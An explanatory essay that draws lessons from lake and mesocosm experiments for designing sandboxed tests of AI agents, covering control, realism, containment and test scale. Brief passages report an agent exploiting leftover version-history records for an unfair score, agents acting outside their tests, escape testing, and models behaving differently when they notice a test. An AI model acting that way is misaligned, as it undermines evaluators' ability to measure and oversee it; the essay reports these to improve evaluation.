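# Realism and control in sandboxed tests of AI agents, with lessons from experimental ecology

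## What sandboxed agent tests and enclosed ecosystems have in common

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. Before developers give an agent real work, they usually test it in a sandbox, a bounded and monitored environment built from simulated, copied or restricted parts of the real one. They hope to learn how the agent will behave in deployment, when real users run it on real systems. Testers simplify a sandbox so that they can explain and reproduce results, but each simplification may remove something the agent will encounter in deployment.

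Ecologists have faced the same difficulty for much longer. To learn what fertiliser does to a lake, they can add it to a bottle of lake water, a tank, a plastic bag hung in the lake, or the lake itself. They have argued for decades over how much they can learn about nature from the smaller experiments. Much of what they have learned about walls, size and repetition also applies to software environments, with two exceptions that come from the agent itself.

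### Agents and their sandboxes

The word "agent" has no standard definition, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows that even leading developers use it differently. OpenAI means "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic means systems in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time.

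Testing an agent differs from testing a chatbot mainly because the agent interacts with an environment. A tester can grade a chatbot by reading its answer to a prompt. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, an agent acts, sees the result and acts again, so no single response captures its performance, and the tester has to supply an environment for it to act in. Much of the grade then comes from the state of that environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight, but the grade depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

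Bug fixing is a simple example. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tests, the agent receives a snapshot of a code repository (the collection of a program's files) and a bug report. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a date function that fails when timestamps include time zones. The agent has to find the fault among thousands of files and write a repair. The agent works in a container, an isolated software workspace that holds the repository and the programs it depends on. Afterwards the tester runs two groups of checks, which *BeyondSWE* (2026) also uses for most of its tasks. The first group failed before the repair and should pass only if the repair is right. The second group passed before and should still pass, so an agent gets no credit for a repair that breaks something else.

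*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) follows the same pattern and adds restrictions. The checks are hidden from the agent and run in a fresh environment without a network connection. No user is available to answer questions, so the agent has to resolve any ambiguity in the request by itself, whereas a working programmer would often ask a colleague. Leaving out such exchanges makes the test less realistic but gives every agent exactly the same task.

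The model does not have to run inside the sandbox. In the software that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built for such tests, the model runs outside, and only its commands are executed inside, on disposable machines. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) explains that this precaution is needed because an agent that can run arbitrary code may put critical systems at risk during its own evaluation. At the time, AISI worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, although it also tested whether an agent could escape.

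Safety is one reason to test agents in a sandbox. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that production databases, live websites and financial systems cannot tolerate an agent's trial and error. Interaction in virtual environments is also cheaper and easier to scale up than in the real world, according to the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026). Anthropic notes that developers can run an agent through thousands of tasks without affecting users.

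The remaining reason is repeatability, because an agent's score depends on much besides the model. Every model runs inside a harness, the software that passes it instructions, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same test. The gap is evidence about the models, at least under those conditions, if both ran in the same harness and environment with the same budget. But if each ran in a harness tuned for it, the gap is between two complete systems, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the models. Small differences can also grow, because one altered observation early in a task may change every later step.

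### Bottles, tanks and whole lakes

Ecological experiments vary in where they happen and in what can get in and out. *The Role of Enclosed Experimental Ecosystems ("Mesocosms") in Ocean Science* (Petersen and Kemp, 2008) describes field and laboratory experiments. In field experiments, researchers manipulate part of nature in place and leave similar areas alone for comparison. In laboratory experiments, they bring the organisms and their surroundings into a controlled facility. Either kind can be open, with water and animals passing freely across its edge, or enclosed. A plastic bag hung in a bay is an enclosed field experiment.

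A microcosm is a small, fully enclosed experiment, such as a bottle of lake water. A mesocosm is a larger and partly natural enclosure, such as an outdoor tank or the bag in the bay. In a whole-ecosystem experiment, researchers deliberately change an entire natural system without enclosing it, for instance by fertilising a lake.

Ecologists have no agreed size limits for microcosms and mesocosms. *Are natural microcosms useful model systems for ecology?* (Srivastava, Kolasa and colleagues, 2004) puts aquatic microcosms below about one litre and mesocosms between 1 and 100 litres. For marine work, PRIMER-e, which makes statistical software for ecologists, puts microcosms below one cubic metre (1,000 litres) and mesocosms at up to 1,000 cubic metres. A 500-litre tank is therefore too big to be a mesocosm under the first scheme and too small under the second. Actual practice is closer to the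 marine scheme. *Multiscale Experiments in Coastal Ecology* (Petersen, Kemp and colleagues, 2003) reports that aquatic mesocosm studies have a median volume of 1.7 cubic metres and a median duration of 49 days, which it describes as small and brief compared with many of the natural processes they are meant to study. Ecologists have studied plankton in containers ranging from half-litre flasks to bags of 1,300 cubic metres, more than two million times the volume.

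The American ecologist Eugene Odum made the best-known plea for the middle of this range in *The Mesocosm* (1984). He argued that environmental science needed more mesocosms, which are bounded, partly enclosed outdoor experiments, to bridge the gap between the laboratory and the real world. Researchers can build several copies of a mesocosm, and it is more realistic than any laboratory. Odum most liked that a team could study single populations and the whole ecosystem at the same time.

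Agent tests span a comparable range. The bug-fixing test resembles a bottle experiment, since one agent works on one task and nothing enters from outside. τ-Bench, one of the tests that Anthropic describes, is closer to a mesocosm because a second model simulates a customer while the agent handles airline bookings or shop returns. At the far end of the range, a company can release two versions of an agent to different groups of real users and compare the results, which is about as close as software testing comes to fertilising a lake.

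### Control, realism and generality

Petersen and colleagues, following a 1980 paper by Kemp and others, say that choosing an experiment's scale means balancing control, realism and generality. Control is "the ability to relate cause and effect, to replicate, and to repeat experiments". Realism is how accurately the results mimic nature. Generality is the breadth of systems to which the results apply. Only the definition of realism needs to change for agents, to how closely a test reproduces the features of deployment that affect the result. If an agent's behaviour depends on how colleagues reply to its emails, a fake office where no colleague ever replies has little realism, even if its letterheads are convincing.

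The wall around an enclosed ecosystem gives researchers more control but makes the experiment less realistic. They can hold light and nutrients steady, change one thing, and build several similar tanks, but the wall also stops the exchange of water, animals and energy that shapes life in an open bay. Petersen and Kemp also describe realism rising and control over conditions falling as experiments grow from simple laboratory set-ups to whole ecosystems, partly because researchers can afford fewer copies of anything large.

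Tests of web search agents involve the same trade-off between realism and control. Zhu and colleagues compare BrowseComp, in which agents look for obscure facts on the live web, with BrowseComp-Plus, which gives them a fixed collection of checked documents. On the live web, a page may vanish or the search engine may rank its results differently from one day to the next, so a wrong answer may result from these changes rather than from a weakness in the model. The fixed collection prevents this, but it also means the test doesn't show how an agent handles vanishing pages and shifting rankings, which it will meet in deployment.

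Petersen and Kemp distinguish generic mesocosms, which are small, highly artificial systems for testing theories that might hold in many ecosystems, from mesocosms that imitate one particular kind of ecosystem, such as a coral reef. They liken the generic kind to studying human physiology in worms and the specific kind to studying it in chimpanzees. Results from either kind can be hard to generalize. The more closely a tank copies one reef, the more elaborate its engineering becomes and the less obvious it is that the result holds elsewhere. A generic tank's results may hold broadly in theory, but they are difficult to apply to any particular lake. According to Srivastava and colleagues, artificial microcosms can show whether an effect can occur, and natural systems show whether it does occur and whether it is important. Likewise, if an agent in a sandbox deletes files it should have kept,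 that is good evidence that it can do so, but much weaker evidence of how often it will.

To partly avoid the trade-off between realism and control, Srivastava and colleagues recommend studying small, naturally enclosed habitats, such as rock pools and the water-filled leaves of pitcher plants. An ecologist can find or prepare dozens of these, and the species inside have evolved together, unlike those in a community assembled in a beaker. Coding tests built from real repositories and real bug reports have some of the same advantage. Moving outdoors does not guarantee realism, however. Petersen and colleagues point out that experimental lakes tend to be orders of magnitude smaller and shallower than the waters about which researchers draw conclusions.

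A test can also lose control without becoming more realistic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grading rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After the faults were repaired and the model was given a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. The original score was a poor guide to the model's ability, and the faults that lowered it had not made the test any more like real research. Test designers have to trade control against realism only once they have removed mistakes like these.

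### Control is not containment

In everyday talk about AI, "control" often means holding a system back, but ecologists use the word only for the ability to trace causes and repeat results. Holding a system back is containment, which means keeping the agent's actions from affecting anything outside the test. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) traces the word "sandbox" to computer security, where it meant running an untrusted program with limited permissions. The paper scores containment separately from a tester's ability to vary conditions and reproduce results. AISI divides a sandbox's isolation further, into limits on the tools an agent may use, barriers between the agent and the host machine, and limits on what the agent can reach over a network.

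Containment and control are easy to confuse because one measure often provides both. Cutting the network connection keeps the agent away from real websites and also fixes what it can see, so every run meets the same conditions. But either can exist without the other. A company that gives two versions of an agent to different groups of customers can isolate the effect of the change, which is control, but every mistake reaches a real person. Similarly, a comparison between an open field plot and an untreated plot beside it may be sound even though water and animals constantly cross the boundary.

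A test can also be contained without being well controlled. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the records that earlier attempts had left in the repository's version history. This can happen without anything leaving the sandbox, but the attempts are no longer separate, and a good score might reflect an earlier attempt's work. Ecologists had a similar problem in the 1970s with CEPEX, a project that studied pollution in huge plastic bags of seawater. In one experiment that Petersen and Kemp recount, the researchers added nutrients to two of three bags and mercury to one of those two, to reduce the tiny animals that graze on algae. The plastic separated each body of water from its surroundings, but with only one bag for each treatment, the researchers could not tell how much of a difference came from the mercury and how much from chance differences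 between bags. The work still taught ecologists something about how grazers limit algae, so a result can be useful without replication, though it is weaker.

Singh and colleagues count whatever gets out of a sandbox despite the safeguards as part of the sandbox's residual risk. Unlike algae in a tank, an AI agent with a working internet connection can act on the world outside its test, and in 2026 some agents did so in the middle of their tests. Also unlike algae, an AI model may notice that it is in a test and behave differently there.

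## The ecologists' dispute over small experiments and whole lakes

In the early 1970s, governments around the Great Lakes were deciding what to do about eutrophication, the overgrowth of algae in lakes enriched by sewage, manure and fertiliser. Algae need carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, and whichever is scarcest relative to their needs limits their growth. States could ban phosphorus from detergents and remove it from sewage, but this would achieve little if carbon was the limiting nutrient. Schindler (1974), in *Eutrophication and Recovery in Experimental Lakes*, complained that many US states had still not passed laws against phosphorus, and blamed much of the delay on confusion about the science. Experiments in bottles had caused part of this confusion.

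### Carbon in the bottle, phosphorus in the lake

In a bottle test, researchers fill bottles with unfiltered lake water, add nutrients, and measure how much the algae grow or photosynthesise over the next few hours or days. If the algae respond to extra carbon, the researchers conclude that carbon was limiting their growth. Some tests pointed to carbon, and Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, recalls that other scientists treated them as proof that cutting phosphorus would not work.

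David Schindler and his colleagues tested the question on whole lakes at the Experimental Lakes Area in northwestern Ontario. One of them, Lake 227, held very little dissolved carbon, about 2 to 3% of the concentration in the lower Great Lakes. If a shortage of carbon could keep any lake clear, it should have done so here. From 1969 they added phosphate and nitrate but no carbon, and within weeks the lake was, in Schindler's words, a "teeming, green soup". Researchers estimate the amount of algae in a lake from the concentration of chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae. Unfertilised lakes in the area had 1 to 5 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre in midsummer, while Lake 227 often passed 100 and for short periods reached 300.

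Schindler, Lean and Fee (1975), in *Nutrient cycling in freshwater ecosystems*, report that bottle tests on the same lake still showed carbon to be limiting for much of a typical day, even as the lake became eutrophic. This was correct for the water in the bottles, because the algae had drawn down its dissolved carbon. But the shortage was a result of the bloom and could not stop it, because carbon dioxide kept entering the lake from the air. The bottles cut off that supply, so the tests left out the process that determined what happened in the lake.

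Schindler got the right answer from a medium-sized experiment before the decisive large one confirmed it. In enclosures of 2 to 3 cubic metres in Lake 227, he found that algae bloomed only when he supplied phosphorus. In 1973 his team checked this in Lake 226, which has two similar basins joined by a shallow neck. They closed the neck with a plastic curtain and added nitrogen and carbon to both basins, but phosphorus only to the northeast one. By early September a bloom covered the northeast basin, while the algae in the other had hardly changed.

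Stewart, Dossena and colleagues (2013), in *Mesocosm Experiments as a Tool for Ecological Climate-Change Research*, point out that nitrogen and phosphorus rise and fall together in nature, so surveys of lakes could not separate their effects. They add that the most important whole-lake experiments became possible only after extensive mesocosm work had supported the idea behind them. The failure of the bottle experiments here was therefore not a failure of small experiments in general.

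*Carbon dioxide stimulates lake primary production* (2018) describes experiments in large ponds where changing the supply of carbon dioxide changed the ecosystem's total photosynthesis. Carbon therefore matters more to a lake's productivity than the older account suggests, but the experiments don't support the earlier claim that a shortage of carbon would protect the Great Lakes from phosphorus.

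### A supply that takes years to build up

If Schindler is right, nitrogen led to the same mistake, but more slowly. The fertilising of Lake 227 never stopped, but the mix of nutrients changed. *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* reports that the fertiliser had twelve parts nitrogen to one of phosphorus by weight at first, four to one from 1975, and only phosphorus since 1990.

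As the share of nitrogen fell, bottle tests often showed that nitrogen was limiting the algae in early summer. Then cyanobacteria that can take nitrogen from the air appeared, and phosphorus again limited the algae. In any single year the air supplied only a small part of the nitrogen the algae needed, but some of that nitrogen sank with dead algae, returned from the sediment and accumulated from year to year. After the researchers stopped adding nitrogen, the amount of algae did not fall.

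Schindler imagines a team of lake scientists who visit in midsummer with standard bottles and mesocosms, unaware that the lake has received only phosphorus for 22 years. They would find an extreme shortage of nitrogen and recommend cutting nitrogen inputs, even though no one was adding nitrogen. He explains the error with a distinction from Peter Vitousek and others. The proximate limiting nutrient is the one algae respond to now, while the ultimate limiting nutrient determines how much algae the lake will support over the long term. Bottle experiments identify the proximate nutrient, but a government that wants a clean lake needs to know the ultimate one.

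Schindler cites an estimate that reducing both nitrogen and phosphorus to meet European rules for the Baltic Sea would cost 3.1 billion euros, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 billion for reducing phosphorus alone.

J. Thad Scott and Mark McCarthy disputed his reading of the lake in 2011, arguing that nitrogen from the air had not made up for the decline in Lake 227's nitrogen stock and that managers should consider cutting nitrogen too. Most estuary scientists also favour reducing nitrogen, either instead of phosphorus or along with it, and some of them think bottles and mesocosms represent estuaries well. Schindler answers that the experiments they rely on lasted only weeks. The carbon result is therefore firmer than the nitrogen one, at least outside lakes like those in Ontario.

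### The charge against small experiments

In *Whole-Ecosystem Experiments*, Schindler (1998) drew on the work in Ontario to compare bottles and mesocosms with whole lakes. He concluded that the smaller experiments often give "highly replicable, but spurious, answers". Every sealed bottle leaves out the air in the same way, so ten bottles can give the same result and all be wrong about the lake. Adding more bottles reduces the effect of chance differences between them, but not an error they all share. Sandboxes carry the same risk. If no run of a coding test includes a user who can answer questions, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate only of how the agent works when it has nobody to ask.

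Schindler gave several reasons why small experiments go wrong. Many containers are too small for a whole community, and the animals they leave out are often predators or species active at night. Experiments also tend to end before slow-growing organisms and chemical cycles have responded. Container walls cut the open water off from the shore and from the catchment, the surrounding land that drains into the lake.

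His later review includes an example from Blelham Tarn, an English lake where researchers installed an enclosure of 10,000 cubic metres, thousands of times the usual volume of a mesocosm. The algae inside slowly declined compared with those in the rest of the lake because the wall kept out nutrients from the catchment.

Schindler wrote that small experiments often mislead unless researchers can design them cleverly enough to mimic the ecosystem's main processes and communities. His own team managed this after what he calls "early blunders". They found that a mesocosm needed a thermocline, the boundary between warm surface water and the colder water below, to produce blooms of nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria like those in the fertilised lakes. Without one, nitrogen from the sediment returned too quickly to the sunlit layer, and the cyanobacteria lost their advantage.

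They could recognise the fault because they could compare their results with those from fertilised lakes. Schindler says that scaling problems are hard to detect without such a comparison. Anyone who runs a small experiment because the large one is impossible cannot make it.

Whole-lake experiments also have scaling problems. Schindler accepted that results from small lakes need correcting before anyone applies them to large ones, and his early work illustrates a different gap. His team added phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon to Lake 304 for two years, then stopped adding the phosphorus. The lake recovered almost completely within a year, and Schindler suggested that eutrophication might be solved "simply and swiftly".

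By 2012 he was citing a review of 35 lakes, most of which took 10 to 15 years to settle after phosphorus inputs fell, and other cases in which full recovery was delayed by up to 40 years. Recovery is usually slow because sediments enriched by years of pollution keep releasing phosphorus. Two years of fertiliser had presumably left less phosphorus in the mud of Lake 304. Although the experiment used a whole lake, that lake did not have the pollution history of the lakes people wanted to clean up.

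### Carpenter and his critics

Stephen Carpenter, another lake ecologist, attacked small experiments two years before Schindler did, in a 1996 paper titled "Microcosm experiments have limited relevance for community and ecosystem ecology". Chalcraft, Binckley and Resetarits (2005), in *Experimental Venue and Estimation of Interaction Strength*, quote him as calling such experiments "irrelevant and diversionary".

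Drenner and Mazumder (1999) published a comment under the same title. They found little information to support Carpenter's suggestion that microcosms are disconnected from natural lakes, and they offered a different view of what such experiments can contribute to research and to training graduate students. Chalcraft and colleagues cite the comment for the more specific complaint that Carpenter's case was confounded. A comparison is confounded when the things compared differ in another way that could explain the result. If the small experiments are also shorter, or study different species, readers can't tell whether size caused a difference in results.

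Carpenter maintained his position in a reply published the same year. In *Moving on up* (2011), Spivak, Vanni and Mette cite both of his papers and Schindler's 1998 paper for the view that only whole-ecosystem experiments give environmentally meaningful results. They tested that view by running the same experiment at several sizes.

### Forty-eight enclosures in Ohio

The team used 48 enclosures of 4, 20, 1,000, 5,000 or 500,000 litres. The largest were experimental ponds, as big as many natural ones. At the three smallest volumes, the team used two shapes, one with more surface area relative to its volume than the other. They filled all the enclosures at the same time with well-mixed water from a single pond, added nitrogen and phosphorus to half of them, and followed the algae for seven days.

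Adding nutrients increased algae in enclosures of every size. Spivak and colleagues describe the effects of volume and shape as weak and inconsistent, and conclude that results of this kind can probably be applied to larger waters. Their description fits the amount of algae, since volume alone had no detectable effect on chlorophyll from day 2 to day 5. It fits less well for the strength of the response, measured as the ratio of chlorophyll in enriched to unenriched enclosures. In their own analysis, volume explained 23 to 53% of the variation in that ratio from day 2 onwards.

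The algae responded least in the 4-litre tubs, which accounted for most of the one clear effect of size. Responses were similar from 20 litres up to the ponds. The 4-litre tubs were also the only ones kept indoors, under artificial light, which may partly explain the weaker response there.

Time had a more consistent effect. The nutrients had no visible effect on chlorophyll before the second day, and the share of the variation they explained then grew from 27% on day 2 to 69% on day 5. Tank shape influenced the strength of the response only on days 2 and 3, so a team's conclusion about shape would have depended on whether it stopped on day 3 or sampled only on day 7.

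Spivak and colleagues then compared their results with 359 earlier freshwater experiments, in containers from 0.02 to 3,200 litres. Nutrients multiplied chlorophyll by a similar average factor, about four in Ohio and three and a half in the earlier work. The very small containers again differed from the rest, but in the opposite direction, with algae responding more strongly below one litre than in larger volumes. The team could not explain the whole pattern. The comparison gives some reason to distrust flasks and to trust experiments above about 20 litres for this question.

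Schindler rejected the conclusion, objecting that neither the experiment nor the earlier studies measured a whole ecosystem, and that they ignored slow processes such as the uptake of nitrogen from the air. The first objection depends on whether a 500,000-litre pond counts as an ecosystem. The second is stronger, because the experiment lasted seven days in the ponds as well as the tubs. The experiment showed that tubs and ponds give similar results over a week, but did not test whether either behaves like a lake over a decade.

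The study also could not show which nutrient governments should cut, because every enriched enclosure received both nitrogen and phosphorus. Spivak and colleagues limit their conclusions mainly to direct effects in open water, over the time that algae take to grow. But they also use those conclusions to support using mesocosms to find out what limits algal growth in larger waters, and Schindler's objections apply to that inference.

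### Direct responses and food webs

The limit to direct effects has a physical basis. Algal cells take phosphate from the water touching them, then divide over the following days. In Lake 227, the plankton took up added phosphate within minutes. This process requires only algae, nutrients, and light, which twenty litres of pond water lit from above can provide. A pond has more of the same, so there is little reason for the response to change with volume unless the container is small enough to alter the light or the temperature.

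In a food web, a change in one population affects others in turn. If fish-eating fish become common in a lake, they reduce the smaller fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The zooplankton then multiply, and the algae decline. To show this, an experiment needs room for large fish and enough time for each population to grow or shrink, and a week-long experiment in a tub has neither.

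*Trophic cascades, nutrients and lake productivity* reports a seven-year experiment on four lakes. The researchers first altered the food webs so that fish-eaters dominated in some lakes and plankton-eaters in others, and then added nutrients. In one lake, both the food web and the dark colour of the water seemed to limit the algae's response. A prediction based only on the amount of nutrients added to that lake would have overestimated the algae.

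Spivak and colleagues agree that food-web responses may be more sensitive to size, though they say this still needs testing. They also acknowledge that earlier experiments in tanks of different dimensions found that size affected light, gas exchange and the biology that depends on them. Given their own result, if tank size changes the outcome of a food-web experiment, the reason is probably not that algae respond differently to nutrients in a larger tank.

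### Tadpoles in tanks and ponds

Ecologists had a similar argument about tadpole experiments. In 2002 David Skelly compared two common settings for studying competition between wood frog and spring peeper tadpoles. He stocked the tadpoles at different densities in cattle tanks in a field and in screened enclosures inside natural ponds. Crowding affected how the tadpoles competed in the tanks but had no detectable effect in the enclosures. Wild wood frog tadpoles from the ponds were closer to the size predicted from the enclosures, so Skelly concluded that the enclosures were more realistic.

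Chalcraft and colleagues objected that Skelly's tanks and enclosures differed in much more than venue. The tanks stood in the open and held well water, leaves from a hardwood forest and rabbit food. The enclosures were partly shaded by trees and held pond water and pond litter. The ponds had also filled earlier in the year than the tanks. Skelly could have matched nearly all of these conditions, for example by filling the tanks with pond water and litter. Because he didn't, any of these differences might have produced the result he attributed to venue. Comparing two AI models in two differently tuned harnesses has the same flaw.

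The enclosures also had a problem that the tanks did not. Their mesh let water through, along with the chemical signals that tadpoles use to detect predators and rivals. According to a study that Chalcraft and colleagues cite, a one-gram snail can release enough of these signals to affect other animals in 250,000 litres of water. Wild tadpoles outside the mesh could also eat algae that would otherwise have reached the ones inside. Every enclosure in a pond may therefore have shared the pond's general conditions, however many tadpoles Skelly had put in it. If so, crowding could strongly affect tadpoles in the pond without causing any difference between the enclosures.

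Skelly's test of realism, a comparison with wild tadpoles, itself favoured the enclosures. The wild tadpoles came from the same ponds as the enclosures, so they shared whatever was peculiar to those ponds. Skelly also plotted the wild tadpoles at their density after many had probably died, but the experimental tadpoles at their starting density. Chalcraft and colleagues calculate that the tanks and the enclosures predict the wild tadpoles' size equally well if the ponds began with about 91 tadpoles per square metre, which would mean that 48% survived. If fewer survived, the tanks predict better. An earlier field study had found that at most 8% of wood frogs survive from egg to young frog. The true starting densities are unknown, but on these figures the tanks, which Skelly called less realistic, probably predicted the wild tadpoles' size better.

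Skelly (2005) replied that as experimental techniques multiply, ecologists have to ask whether and how their own choices affect the outcome. His critics did not dispute this, but they thought it more efficient to identify which element of the natural setting matters and test it directly.

*Simulating Selective Mortality on Tadpole Populations in the Lab Yields Improved Estimates* (Melvin and Houlahan, 2014) follows an earlier review by the same researchers, which found that about 12% of tadpoles die in laboratory experiments, 34% in mesocosms, 64% in field enclosures and 95% in whole ecosystems. They suspected that small tadpoles die first in nature, and that laboratory tanks therefore keep animals that would have died in a pond.

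They raised wood frogs in aquaria at low and high densities. They removed 60% of the tadpoles from some of the crowded aquaria during the experiment, taking either the smallest, the largest or a random selection. They also compared low and high densities in four natural ponds, each divided by plastic sheets. The effect of crowding in the laboratory came closest to its effect in the ponds when they removed the smallest tadpoles. They judged the match by eye, and their counts in the ponds were rough. Still, restoring one missing process made the 10-litre aquaria more realistic without making them larger.

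### What has to fit inside the container

Neither side gave up its position. Schindler, Carpenter and others (2016) still held that short, small experiments with added nutrients "often give spurious and confusing results" about cyanobacterial blooms. Stewart and colleagues reviewed experiments on climate change and found that mesocosms had reproduced at least some key patterns from global surveys and models. They thought this had eased Carpenter's worries "to some extent".

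The two views conflict less than their tone suggests, because they concern different processes. A result carries over to nature when the container has room for the organisms involved, the experiment lasts until the process behind the result has run its course, and anything that process draws from outside can still get in. Volume alone is a poor guide. An enclosure of 2 cubic metres was big enough to show that algae need phosphorus, while one of 10,000 cubic metres was too closed to keep its algae growing as the lake's did.

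A sandbox that holds a repository and its checks is enough to test whether an AI agent can find the fault in a date function. Adding more repositories won't help test what the agent does when a colleague objects to the repair a week later. That would take a simulated colleague and a longer test.

It is hard to know in advance which conditions a process depends on. The scientists who found carbon limitation in their bottles could not tell from the bottles that the missing air mattered, and repeating the test would only have made them more confident. The experiment on the fertilised lake revealed the error. For developers of AI agents, the nearest equivalent is to compare what an agent did in the sandbox with what it later does in deployment.

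## How the length and complexity of a test change its result

A large experimental tank usually differs from a small one in more than size. Ecologists tend to build cylindrical tanks in the same proportions, with a depth about four and a half times the radius. A larger tank of that shape has less wall, sediment and open surface per litre of water, so if algae grow differently in it, any of these could be the reason. Petersen and colleagues, who found this pattern in earlier studies, spent ten years at the University of Maryland running experiments that varied scale itself.

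They use "scale" for three groups of variables. Time includes how long an experiment lasts and how often researchers disturb or sample it. Space includes depth, area, volume and shape. Complexity includes the number of species, the length of the food chain and the number of connected habitats.

Changing the size, length or complexity of a test can alter its result in two ways. A fundamental scale effect also occurs in nature. For example, algae get less light on average in deep water than in shallow water, whether in a bay or a tank. An artifact of enclosure, such as algae growing on a tank's walls, occurs only because of the container. Researchers can use a fundamental effect to predict what happens in deeper water, but they have to remove an artifact or correct for it.

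### Fifteen tanks in Maryland

The team built 15 cylindrical tanks, three for each of five combinations of depth and radius. In the table, the radii and the depths of B and D are calculated from the volumes and proportions the team reports.

| Tank type | Volume (cubic metres) | Depth (metres) | Radius (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
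| D | 10 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| E | 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Tanks A, C and E have the same depth, while B, C and D have the same shape. A and B hold the same volume, and so do D and E. The team can therefore compare tanks to distinguish between rival explanations. If volume determines a result, D and E should give the same result. If depth determines it, D and E should differ, while A, C and E should match even though E holds a hundred times as much water as A. An effect of the walls should vary with the radius, because a narrow cylinder has more wall area per litre.

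All the tanks started with water and sediment from Chesapeake Bay and had 12 hours of artificial light a day. The team replaced a tenth of the water daily and stirred the tanks to imitate the tides.

The team predicted how depth would affect photosynthesis. Light falls on the surface, so every square metre receives the same amount however deep the water is. When light is scarce, photosynthesis under each square metre should therefore equal a constant, C₁, and photosynthesis per cubic metre should be C₁/z, where z is the depth. Nutrients are dissolved throughout the water, so when they are scarce, photosynthesis per cubic metre should equal a constant, C₂, and the total under each square metre should be C₂ × z.

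Results from experiments lasting four to six weeks matched both predictions. The team then added a pulse of nutrients to the nutrient-starved tanks, and for a while the pattern moved towards the one for scarce light. This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the scarce resource had changed in these tanks.

The ratio of wall area to water volume in a cylindrical tank of radius r is 2/r, so the team expected the wall algae's share of photosynthesis to be proportional to 1/r. The share fell in wider tanks but didn't follow the predicted curve, because the productivity of each square metre of wall also depended on the tank's width. More light or nutrients may have reached the walls of wider tanks. In a later computer model, the artifact from wall growth became acceptably small when the walls were cleaned twice a week and the tank's radius was at least 2 metres. The widest of the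 team's 15 tanks was slightly narrower than that, and few published studies mention cleaning the walls.

### From the tank to the bay

To test whether the depth rule held in nature, the team compared the tanks with spring measurements from Chesapeake Bay. For photosynthesis and the mass of zooplankton, a curve fitted to the tanks alone was almost identical to one fitted to the tanks and the bay together. The tanks produced an equally neat curve for the nitrogen that sediment returns to the water, but this curve predicted the bay badly. The team suspected that it had disturbed the sediment just before the experiments and that its stirring was unrealistic near the bottom. So a smooth relationship between scale and result within a set of tests is weak evidence that the relationship holds outside them.

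Longer experiments were not always more realistic. The team put bay anchovies, small fish that eat zooplankton, into tanks C, D and E. The fish grew faster in tanks with more water per square metre of wall, probably because fish that keep meeting walls feed less efficiently. After 30 days, anchovies in the two largest types of tank had grown about as fast as wild ones. In a 74-day experiment, the anchovies grew much more slowly, and the team thinks they ate the zooplankton faster than it could recover. But the longer experiment also had four fish per cubic metre instead of two, so duration may not be the only cause.

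In artificial salt marshes, results became more realistic over time. Plants grew considerably faster than in natural marshes for the first two years, then slowed to normal rates. Most experiments on artificial marshes last days or weeks, so they may capture only the early fast growth.

Petersen and colleagues suggest running an experiment for at least one or two generations of its main organisms. Algae in the tanks replaced themselves in about 1.4 days and marsh plants in about three months, so a month-long experiment would cover about 20 generations of algae but only a third of a generation of marsh plants. When the team plotted growth against generations instead of days, both showed a similar boom and decline.

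The team also found a way to imitate a larger space without building one. In open water, a school of anchovies passes through, eats heavily and leaves, but in a tank the fish stay. The team kept four fish per cubic metre in some tanks all the time, and repeatedly added and removed 14 per cubic metre in others. The total hours of feeding were equal. Zooplankton were more abundant in the tanks with visiting fish because they could recover between visits. Designers of agent tests could send an agent its requests in bursts, as a real office might, without simulating a larger office.

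### What size means for an agent

The length of an agent test can mean the time a person would need for the task, the number of steps the agent takes, or the amount of computing the agent can use before the tester stops it. Size can mean the amount of code in a repository or the number of files in an organisation. Complexity includes the people, rules and other agents that the agent must deal with.

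The length and complexity of a test tend to change together, as depth and wall area do in ordinary tanks. A longer programming task often involves a larger codebase and vaguer instructions. To separate these variables, as the Maryland experiments did, a tester could plant the same fault in a small and a large repository, then set short and long tasks in each.

A computing budget can easily distort a test's result. If an agent fails only because the tester stopped it, and nobody would have stopped it in deployment, the failure is an artifact of the test. Short tests can also hide problems. One set of safety audits stops after 30 turns, while some of the runs that led to incidents in 2026 lasted 10 to 34 hours.

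### Tasks measured in human hours

The best-known measure of scale for agents is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

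METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits the curve P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b) to the results. Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the human time at which P is one half.

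*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about two hours for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019.

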